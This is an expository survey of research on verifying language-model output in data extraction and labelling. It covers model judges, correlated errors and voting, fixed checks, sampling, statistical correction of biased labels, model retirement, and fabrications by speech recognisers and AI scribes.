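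People also make mistakes when they extract data by hand. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) cites an examination of 201 systematic reviews, which combine the results of earlier medical studies. About 85% of the reviews contained at least one mistake in the data the reviewers had extracted.

### Models as reviewers

Having a model review every row costs little, but a model that reviews its own output may repeat its mistakes. For example, a model that reads 04.03.26 as 3 April when it fills in a table will probably read it the same way when it checks the table.

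A model can also miss errors in someone else's work. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review protocol*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten documents and a table of information that a person had extracted from them. The table was accurate, but Claude suggested 53 changes, of which the researchers thought 12 might add something. They then planted 39 errors, including wrong dates, random sentences, and columns or rows with their contents swapped, and Claude found two of them.

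Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a current model would probably find more errors. The researchers also gave it five documents together and asked about the whole table at once. It might have done better with one row and one document at a time.

Many developers use one model as a judge to decide whether to accept another model's output. *Beyond Consensus (2025)* found that such judges accept too many invalid outputs. When a majority of judges had to reject an output, the panel caught only 19.2% of the invalid ones. A rule that let a minority of judges veto an output caught 30.9% and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. If 100 outputs out of 1,000 were invalid, the veto would reject about 31 of them, along with about 40 valid ones. GPT 5.4 was similarly lenient when it rated documents in DELEGATE-52.

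Judges can also be too strict. For *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), two people rechecked 60 verdicts by a model judge. The judge had passed none of the 34 wrong answers, but it had rejected 10 of the 26 right ones because of a different wording, name or unit. These rejections suggest that the judge was comparing each answer with an expected one, which is easier than judging without one. Because the sample had only 34 wrong answers, the judge could still be passing up to about 8% of wrong answers overall.

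A language model that judges answers without a reference has to rely on its own answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions by marking each model's answers against the judge's. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because an answer counted as right whenever both models made the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models, because a right answer counted as wrong on any question the judge missed. In several cases, the overrating was especially large for models from the judge's own company.

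### Why a vote needs independent errors

Another way to check a model's answer is to give several models the same task and compare their answers. If three models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are right 97.2% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the models tend to fail on the same inputs.

Engineers had the same hope for ordinary programs, but the 27 versions in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson point out in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990) that this happened even though each version was very reliable by itself. Supporters of voting criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the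 one problem they had studied.

The main obstacle to this method used to be the cost of writing several versions. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made writing them cheap, and that people have started to experiment with the method again. But the versions may be less independent than before if one model writes them all.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

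share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models check 1,000 invoices that are in dollars, and each has to say whether the invoice is in euros. One wrongly says yes to 10% of them and the other to 5%:

| Correlation between errors | Invoices that both get wrong | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.3 | about 25 | about 51% |
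| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 | 0% |

So two models with the same accuracy can be an excellent check on each other or no check at all. The formula applies to yes-or-no questions. When the answer is an amount, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, and that disagreement would reveal a problem.

#### How alike models' errors are

Kim and colleagues compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have agreed 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

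The 33% is easy to exceed, because many questions have one wrong option that is more tempting than the others, and even people who had never met would tend to pick it. In data transformation, the chance that two wrong answers match depends on the type of error. There are many ways to miscopy a long number, so two models that both get it wrong will seldom write the same thing. But there is only one other natural way to read 04.03.26, so two models that misread it will give the same wrong date.

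For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (Kohli, 2026)*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a standard formula from survey statistics, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors:

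effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more similar judges can't raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6, where φ is the correlation. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. When all nine agreed, they were right in 90.9% of cases, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would have been right in 99.99%. People often disagree about such sentences too, so the results may be worse than they would be for extracting an invoice number. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews? (2026)* reports a similar pattern for models that select research papers. The models agreed strongly but weren't very accurate, so there was little to gain from combining them.

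People often recommend mixing models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations instead of its text. With one method of reading the activations, choosing a pair from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates also mattered, because a partner's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its greater independence.

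Voting among models also can't correct the answer to a question that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the roughly 2.1% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The estimate is rough because there were so few problems, and some of the 17 may have wrong reference answers, as many database questions do.

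Voting among runs of one model has the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on very hard science questions, running each question 50 times. When at least 80% of the runs agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time. The result shows that a model can be very consistent on questions it can't answer, though both models are old and the questions were far harder than copying an invoice.

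#### Agreement in data extraction

Gun studied a task much closer to everyday data work. Four open-weight models searched passages from 15,600 annual reports by American companies for numerical conditions in loan agreements, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. Gun then ran models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the full text of a sample of the reports.

The second reading confirmed the condition in 138 of 140 reports where all four models had found one. About one in 20 of the reports where all four had found nothing did contain a condition. Gun estimates that all four models missed the condition in about one in eight of the reports that had one. Someone who reviewed only the reports on which the models disagreed would not have seen these misses.

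Gun traced all 16 misses in the sample to rules that the four models shared. For example, keyword rules selected the passages the models saw, and the prompt didn't ask for certain kinds of clause. A fifth model following the same rules would have missed these conditions too. The rate of about one in 20 depends on a broad definition of what counts, and drops to about one in 100 under a narrow one. The second reading was also done by models, so it may have missed some conditions as well.

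A related problem affects Gorbett and colleagues' method for finding shared errors without reference answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, both have made a mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the method misses the error because their answers are consistent. In the paper's example, two models share ten errors, and the method proves six of them.

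### Where voting works

Voting works well when a model's mistakes are occasional slips. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Their version takes over a million moves, and one wrong move ruins the solution. They had a model choose each move separately, sampling answers until one was a set number of votes ahead of every other, and the system finished without an error.

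If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 100 million moves. But voting can also make results worse. If a model reads an ambiguous date correctly only 10% of the time, the same formula gives the right reading less than a 0.02% chance of winning the vote. Meyerson and colleagues say informally that the right answer must be likely to come up and that no wrong answer may be more likely.

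They also discarded answers in the wrong format instead of repairing them, because a formatting mistake may be a sign that the reasoning went wrong too. Constrained decoding removes that sign by forcing every answer into the right format.

Sanlier and colleagues make a good case for using agreement between models to decide which extracted data a person should check. They had four leading models of early 2026 extract 22 fields from each of 91 medical papers. Some fields were simple, and others required an understanding of a study's methods. All four models gave the same answer for 910 of 1,994 items. These answers matched the experts' exactly in 85.8% of cases, and in meaning in 95.3%.

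Agreement was a much better guide for simple fields than for difficult ones:

| Type of field | Unanimous answers | Share that matched the experts exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 524 | 96.6% |
| Medium | 365 | 73.2% |
| Difficult | 21 | 38.1% |

The researchers calculated that accepting unanimous answers, and quickly checking those on which three models agreed, would cut reviewing work by about 59%. This assumes that a quick check takes a fifth as long as a full one, which they didn't measure. Accepting unanimous answers would also let through the 43 that were wrong in meaning. That may be acceptable for a literature review, but a payroll department would probably want a further check.

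*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that single models extracted data with about 80% accuracy, but when GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus gave the same answer, it was right 94% of the time. The rate of invented values also fell, from about 2.5% to 0.25%. Part of the improvement is probably because models agree more often on easy items.

### Fixed checks

An ordinary program can check an output without making a judgement about it. Suppose a company's accounting system contains 1,300 invoices, and a manager asks a model for a table of the 1,000 that the company issued in March, with the number, customer, currency and amount of each. Here are five mistakes that the model could make:

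- It drops three rows.
- It swaps two amounts, so invoice 2041 has the 130.00 that belongs to invoice 2042, and 2042 has the 310.00 that belongs to 2041.
- It misplaces a decimal point and turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00.
- It lists an invoice in dollars when it should be in euros.
- It uses the wrong filter and selects invoices due in March instead of those issued in March.

A developer could write these checks:

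- **Row count:** compare the number of rows with the number of invoices that the filter selects in the accounting system.
- **Control total:** add up the amount column and compare the sum with the same sum in the accounting system.
- **Match by key:** look up every invoice number on both sides and compare all the fields.
- **Permitted values:** require the currency to be euros, dollars or pounds, and the amount to be between 0 and 50,000.
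- **Altered input:** add an invented invoice, issued on 31 March and due on 30 April, and run the transformation again. The table should gain exactly one row.

The row count, control total and match by key all depend on knowing which invoices belong in the table. Suppose the developer copies the filter from the model's work. If the model makes each mistake separately, the results are:

| Mistake | Row count | Control total | Match by key | Permitted values | Altered input |
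|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three dropped rows | caught | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| Two swapped amounts | missed | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| Misplaced decimal | missed | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| Wrong currency | missed | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| Wrong filter | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught |

Small changes to the example would change some of these results. A row count misses three dropped rows if the model also repeats three others. A control total misses dropped rows if their amounts add up to zero, as those of an invoice and its credit note do. It would catch the wrong currency if the program kept a separate total for each currency. The limit of 50,000 would have caught the misplaced decimal point if the point had moved two places, making the amount 125,000.00.

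Matching by key is the strongest of these checks, but it requires a list of the correct values that a program can read. If the invoices are scanned paper, no such list exists, and the developer may have only the totals printed on the pages. If the list exists and the task is only to copy columns from it, an ordinary program could have made the table. The check is more useful when the model has done something harder, such as reorganising the data, that should have left the original values unchanged.

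The wrong filter passes the first three checks because the checks and the output share the same mistake, which is also why Gun's four models agreed on wrong answers. The manager could catch the mistake by comparing the table with an independent figure, such as the sales department's count of invoices for March. Without such a figure, even a perfect match for every row is little evidence that no rows are missing. The table of leases, for example, listed six tenancies correctly but omitted three others.

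Software testers call the altered-input check metamorphic testing. The tester doesn't need to know the right output, only how it should change when the input changes. For instance, shuffling the invoices should leave the total unchanged, and doubling every amount should double the total. The check works best when the model generates a program, because the program applies the same filter each time. If the model writes the table itself, it might use the wrong filter on the real run and the right one on the test.

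Fixed checks can also cause errors. Gun's program discarded any record whose quotation it couldn't find in the source passage, which is a sensible defence against fabrication. It also ignored any limit it couldn't convert to a number. Some contracts state the limit as a formula, so this second rule removed conditions that Gun wanted to count.

### Checking a sample

When no program can compare the output with the source, a person often checks a random sample of rows. This usually finds common errors but is likely to miss rare ones.

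Suppose three of the table's 1,000 rows contain wrong values, and a reviewer checks 100 rows. The chance that the sample misses all three is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × (898/998) ≈ 0.73

so the reviewer has a 27% chance of seeing at least one. If the reviewer notices only 63% of the errors in the sample, like Panko's students, the chance of finding one falls to about 18%. For a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one of the three, it would need to have 631 rows. If 30 rows were wrong instead, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

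A reviewer who samples rows from the output cannot discover that a row is missing. If the model has dropped three invoices, the reviewer could check all 997 remaining rows and find every one correct. To find missing rows, the reviewer has to draw invoices from the accounting system and search for each one in the table. A sample of 100 March invoices again has a 27% chance of including at least one of the three, while a row count would always reveal the gap.

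To find the wrong filter, the reviewer should sample from all 1,300 invoices and use each sampled invoice's issue date to decide whether it belongs in the table. A sample of only the invoices the model selected can reveal some that don't belong, but none that the filter wrongly left out.

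## Studies of what undetected errors do to later results

People often use a model's output in a further calculation, such as a total or a comparison between two groups. Most research on how errors affect these calculations covers labelling, where a model assigns each text a category or a score. The size of the error in the final result depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

### How a small error rate can create a difference

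Suppose a retailer has 10,000 customer emails from each of two branches, North and South, and wants to know which branch gets more complaints about late delivery. The true rate is 10% at both. A model finds 90% of the real complaints at each branch, but it also mislabels 2% of the other emails at North and 6% at South as complaints, perhaps because South's customers often mention delivery dates when they write about something else.

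| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Real complaints | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real complaints that the model finds | 900 | 900 |
| Other emails that it labels as complaints | 180 | 540 |
| Measured complaints | 1,080 (10.8%) | 1,440 (14.4%) |

The model labels 95.4% of the emails correctly, but its errors make South seem to get a third more complaints than North when there is no difference. The usual 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points, and having the model label more emails would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

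If p is the true rate, s the share of real cases that the model finds, and f the share of other items that it wrongly labels as cases, then

measured rate = ps + (1 − p)f = f + p(s − f)

When s and f are the same for both groups, f cancels in the subtraction, and the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by s − f. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.02, a true difference of 5 points is measured as 4.4. Errors like these shrink a real difference but don't produce one where none exists. When f differs between the groups, the measured difference also includes the gap in f multiplied by the share of items that aren't cases. In this example, that share is 0.9 and the gap is 4 points, which gives an error of 3.6 points.

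Rare categories are especially vulnerable. If only 1% of emails were complaints, the same model would report 2.9% for North and 6.8% for South.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls the two kinds of error random and systematic, and warns that either can distort an analysis even when accuracy is high. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared them in a simulation where an AI system labels 10,000 patient records for a researcher who wants to know whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse reactions than an older drug. The true effect is a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

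| Errors in the labels | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of labels flipped at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% of those to the old one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% of those to the old one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labels give the estimate closest to the truth. The last two sets of labels are almost equally accurate, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous.

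### Misses that a check of positive labels can't find

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found a similar problem in real data. A 7-billion-parameter model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and Farahat used the labels to estimate how much more remote jobs pay than comparable on-site jobs.

The usual check is to read a sample of the postings labelled remote and count how many really are. This model would have passed easily, because it labelled fewer than 1% of on-site jobs as remote. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than the ones it found. The model tended to label jobs correctly when a short posting mentioned remote work at the top, and to miss them when a long posting mentioned it only once, and long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs.

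As a result, the estimated pay gap was about 9%, when the corrected figure was about 15%. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared, so most of it came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many. The study used one dataset and one small model, and a stronger model would probably miss fewer jobs. But a reviewer who reads only the items labeled positive can't find misses in any dataset.

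### How often the conclusion changes

Yang and Wang also redid two published studies with labels from eight open-weight models. One was a trial of a literacy programme in American primary schools. Trained raters had scored the pupils' essays, and their scores gave an estimated effect of 0.44. With the models' scores, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the raters' didn't give the estimate closest to 0.44.

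The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. With the original labels, the answer was yes. Labels from some models gave the same result, but those from two of the eight gave the opposite. Deciding whether a news item credits an official takes judgement, and the original labels came from crowd workers, so the models' labels aren't necessarily the wrong ones.

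The largest study of this kind is *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. "LLM hacking" means reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model or prompt, intentionally or not.

The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, such as deciding whether a text is humorous or whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically right-wing. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels, with at least five prompts per task. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a model's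 conclusion as wrong if only one of the two tests found a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where the human labels show none | 26.3% | 25.8% | 8.0% |
| Misses a difference that the human labels show | 31.7% | 59.1% | 93.0% |
| Finds a difference in the wrong direction | 4.3% | 15.7% | 4.3% |
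| Overall share of wrong conclusions | 31.2% | 50.3% | 52.6% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of the 18 models, and the smallest Llama model did barely better than random labels. Random labels seldom produce a false difference because they are unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o produced false differences more than three times as often as random labels did, as one would expect if its errors differ between groups. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the difference's size was off by about 40% on average.

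High accuracy didn't reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels scored 96% on a measure of accuracy but still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Across tasks, the rate of wrong conclusions ranged from about 5% for humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology. A dishonest researcher could easily have produced a false finding by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%.

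These rates are probably higher than a company would see when extracting dates from contracts, because many of the tasks depend on judgement and the models are now old. The measure is also strict. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the conclusion counts as wrong, although the two results are nearly the same. False positives were most common in such borderline cases, at close to 70%, but Baumann and colleagues also found substantial error rates far from the significance threshold. They acknowledge that the human labels only estimate the truth, and report that their results held up when they allowed for this.

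Several measures reduced the risk:

- Larger models did better, though the improvement levelled off. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's rate only from 36.6% to 31.6%.
- Choosing the model that did best on a hand-labelled sample lowered the rate by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.
- Using 100 human labels and no model at all cut false positives to around 10%.
- Using 1,000 human labels alone brought the overall rate down to about 20%, lower than any method that involved a model.
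- Statistical correction brought false positives down to about the intended 5%, but increased the share of missed differences by up to 60 points.

The 1,000 human labels may have worked well partly because the datasets were small. None had more than 10,000 items, so the sample covered at least a tenth of each. In a collection of a million documents, 1,000 labels would be too few to detect many small differences that labelling everything would reveal.

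### Correcting an estimate with a hand-checked sample

Reviewers usually check a sample to find out whether the output contains errors. The same kind of sample can also correct the final estimate, and the best-known method is the one that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For an average or a rate, the formula is

corrected mean = mean of the model's values on all items + mean of (true value − model's value) on the checked items

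For the retailer, an email's value is 1 if it is a complaint and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a person reads another 500 randomly chosen emails from each branch, the model labels them too, and its errors occur exactly as often as expected:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rate on 10,000 emails | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Missed complaints among the 500 checked | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms among the 500 checked | 9 | 27 |
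| Mean error | (5 − 9)/500 = −0.8 points | (5 − 27)/500 = −4.4 points |
| Corrected rate | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The false difference disappears. A real sample would contain slightly more or fewer errors, so the corrected rates need a margin of error. For 95% confidence, it is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors/n + variance of the model's values/N)

where n is the number of checked items and N the number of items that only the model has labelled. This gives ±1.6 points for North and ±2.3 for South. Someone who ignored the model and used only the 500 checked emails would have a margin of ±2.6 points for each branch. To match the corrected margins without a model, a person would have to read about 1,370 emails from North and 660 from South. The model saves more work at North because it makes fewer errors there.

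The corrected difference between the branches is zero, with a margin of ±2.8 points. The uncorrected margin was only ±0.9 points, but it was centered on an incorrect estimate. With the wider margin, the retailer would probably miss a real difference of 2 points, which helps explain why Baumann and colleagues found more missed differences after correction.

The method works for any model, however bad, but it has conditions. The checked items must come from the same population as the rest. If the person reads only emails from January, and the model does worse in December, the correction will be wrong. The model must also be independent of the checked items, so a developer can't adjust the prompt to fix errors in those 1,000 emails and then use the same emails for the correction. The person's labels must also be correct.

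The retailer also has to correct each branch separately. Pooling the two samples gives a mean error of −2.6 points, which would change the rates to 8.2% and 11.8% and leave the false difference unchanged. If the model's errors are so rare that a small sample contains none, the correction is zero and the margin is too narrow.

If a model is inaccurate enough, adding its labels makes the margin of error wider than using the checked items alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight that sets how much the estimate relies on the model. A weight of one gives the formula above, and a weight of zero uses only the checked items. The formula for the mean is older than language models, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator.

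A related method, design-based supervised learning, corrects each item's value before the analysis, so that researchers can use the corrected values in a regression. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. An unchecked item keeps its predicted value, which in the simplest case is the model's label. A checked item gets

predicted value + (true value − predicted value)/π

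where π is the probability that the item was chosen for checking. Suppose the retailer's 500 checked emails from South are among the 10,000, so that π is 5%. A false alarm then gets the value 1 + (0 − 1)/0.05 = −19. This makes no sense for a single email, but it makes the total right, because each checked error stands for about 20 errors in the whole collection. For South, the model's 1,440 complaints plus 20 × (5 − 27) equals 1,000.

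The researcher must know π for every document, and it must always be above zero. It can vary between documents, so a person can check more of the ones that seem difficult. Egami and colleagues show that the correction is worthwhile even for good labels. In a simulation with 90% accurate labels, uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

Both methods treat the hand-checked labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses cases where people make mistakes too. Farahat found a possible example, in which a person reading job postings seemed more inclined to mark well-paid jobs as remote when the salaries were visible, though the evidence was inconclusive. Farahat's own correction therefore hides the salaries, and it samples from both the jobs the model labelled remote and those it didn't.

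### Four sources of labelling error

A correction works without anyone knowing why the labels are wrong. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, try to reduce the errors at their source. The version they posted in April 2026 divides labelling error into four parts and tests each on tasks from management research:

- **Guidelines.** The instructions may leave the categories unclear. After research assistants had labelled examples, discussed their disagreements and rewritten the guidelines, agreement between the model and the human labels rose by 0.1 to 0.5. The scale is Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.
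- **Human reference labels.** People who had helped to write the guidelines agreed with each other more than people who had only read them. When they classified what customers wanted in service chats, the figures were 0.61 and 0.23.
- **Prompt.** Putting the guidelines in a different part of the prompt made no statistically significant difference.
- **Model.** No model was best at everything. On finding the point where a conversation breaks down, agreement ranged from 0.22 for o3-mini to 0.74 for DeepSeek-R1.

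Part of the gain from better guidelines comes from how the reference labels were made. People had used the rewritten guidelines to make them, so a model given the same guidelines had an advantage over one given the old ones.

Cheng and colleagues also found signs that models can share people's mistakes. On the service chats, most models agreed more with the people who had only read the guidelines than with those who had written them. A researcher who used the first group's less careful labels as a reference would have overrated those models.

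In a simulation by Cheng and colleagues with a true effect of 1.0, ordinary practice gave an average estimate of 0.70, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value 32% of the time. With the improved procedure, the average estimate rose to 0.93 and the interval's coverage to 90%. But the researchers chose the error rates for both cases, including a drop in human error from 15% to 2%, so the simulation shows how much such an improvement would help and doesn't test whether the procedure achieves it.

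### When the model is no longer available

To repeat a study, researchers can train new people to follow the old guidelines, but they can't use a commercial model after the company has withdrawn it. Cheng and colleagues treat the withdrawal of models as a separate threat to reproducibility. They mention GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in 2025, brought back, and removed again in 2026.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 5,242 medical papers that used common models. In 42% of cases, the model had already been retired when the paper was published or was due to be retired within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that about a third of papers that use closed models already depend on one that no longer exists, and that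 only 14% of mentions of major providers' models identify the exact version. Many are just "ChatGPT", so nobody could repeat the work exactly even if every old version were still running.

When a model is no longer available, others can still rerun a study's statistics and check a sample of the labels by hand, if the researchers published them. But they can't test whether the model would give the same labels again, or label new data in the same way. If the model generated a program, they can still run it.

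Cheng and colleagues recommend testing an open-weight model as a backup, since anyone can keep a copy of one. For every task where a closed model did best, they found at least one open-weight model whose accuracy wasn't detectably different from the closed model's. But their samples had only a few hundred documents, so they could have missed a gap of several points. Two models with the same accuracy can also make different mistakes, and in Yang and Wang's simulation this was enough to change an estimate from 0.37 to 1.43.

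### Summaries that change a decision

The later step can also be another model's decision. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, studied 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, all from large American companies. One model summarised each text to about 4% of its length. A second model then judged whether the text was bearish, neutral or bullish, roughly equivalent to advice to sell, hold or buy.

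As a baseline, the researchers also had the second model reread the full text. The table shows how often its judgement differed from its original one, averaged over the two models used in that role, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the summaries, and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a second version for the last row.

| What the second model reads | Filings | Earnings calls |
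|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary with instructions to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, after a check against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

An ordinary summary changed the judgement more than four times as often as a rerun did, so randomness in the second model explains only a small part of the effect. The rerun figure is an average across two judges, Gemini and Claude, which differed. *Flippin' heck* (Klement, 2026), a post in the newsletter Klement on Investing, puts Gemini's rerun figure for filings at about 11%, which would leave Claude at about 3%. With summaries, the two were much closer, at 33% and 30%.

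The summaries could be accurate and still mislead. In one earnings call, the managers of Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer, described a large missile-defence project as an opportunity but said they couldn't yet quantify it. A summary that mentions the opportunity but omits this caveat contains nothing false. Across the filings, caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the source but 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had changed the judgement, 37% of the judgements reverted to the original. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored only 16–19%.

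Asking for the context in the prompt gave most of the improvement. The more elaborate method, with two summaries and a check, was not significantly better.

Summarising isn't strictly a data transformation, because a text has many acceptable summaries. A changed judgement isn't always a mistake, since the judgement based on the full text may be wrong. Lee and colleagues compared a commercial system's forecasts of share returns with the actual returns, using the same three quarters of company reports. Compared with forecasts from the full texts, the correlation with actual returns was about an eighth lower for forecasts from ordinary summaries and 8.3% higher for forecasts from the checked summaries.

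## Observation of systems in real use

Doctors, researchers and software companies also use models for work that other people depend on, and some have published accounts of the results. These accounts cover real inputs, which most experiments can only approximate, but they usually include only the errors that someone noticed.

### Speech transcription

Transcription is a data transformation because the recording determines the correct text. If nobody is speaking, the correct text is empty. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied how often OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, adds sentences that nobody said. The study used 13,140 short clips from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. These were research recordings, but the researchers transcribed them with the service that OpenAI sold to developers, using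 its default settings.

Each clip had a human transcript for reference. The researchers ran every clip twice, once in April and once in May 2023, and used a program to pick out clips where the two outputs differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. People then reviewed those clips. In one, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first run added an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

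The reviewers confirmed invented passages in 187 clips, or 1.4%. Those clips produced 312 faulty transcripts, so 125 clips had inventions in both runs and 62 in only one. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses any invention that is identical in both runs. Some inventions were stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching!", which seem likely to repeat word for word.

The researchers judged 38% of the faulty transcripts to be harmful because they contained violence, false information about people, or text that imitated an authority, such as a link to a website. One transcript turned a speaker's description of a boy with an umbrella into a description of a killer. Invented passages were more common for people who spoke with long silences, as people with aphasia often do. A clinic for stroke patients can therefore expect a higher rate of invented passages than the average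 for all speakers.

These results are now more than three years old, but newer speech recognisers still invent text when there is nothing to transcribe. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several on noise, and even strong ones such as Qwen3-ASR wrote something for more than 25% of the files. For Whisper large-v3, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% on clips without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured 86.9% for the same model on other clips, and cut it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activations. These rates can't be compared with the 1.4%, because any output counts as an error in these tests. In a real meeting, the rate of invented text would depend on how much of the recording is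 silence or noise.

### Clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. It has to choose what to include as well as transcribe what was said, so doctors can disagree about whether the note is missing something.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts for errors. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

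| Type of error | Drafts affected | Severity 1–3 | Severity 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 57 | 7 |
| Fabrication | 41 (11.5%) | 32 | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 28 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 2 |

Of the drafts, 68% had no errors, and 19 (5.3%) had at least one serious error. Omissions were more common than fabrications, but only 11% of omissions were serious, compared with 22% of fabrications. That difference may not be reliable because there were so few serious errors. One draft left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

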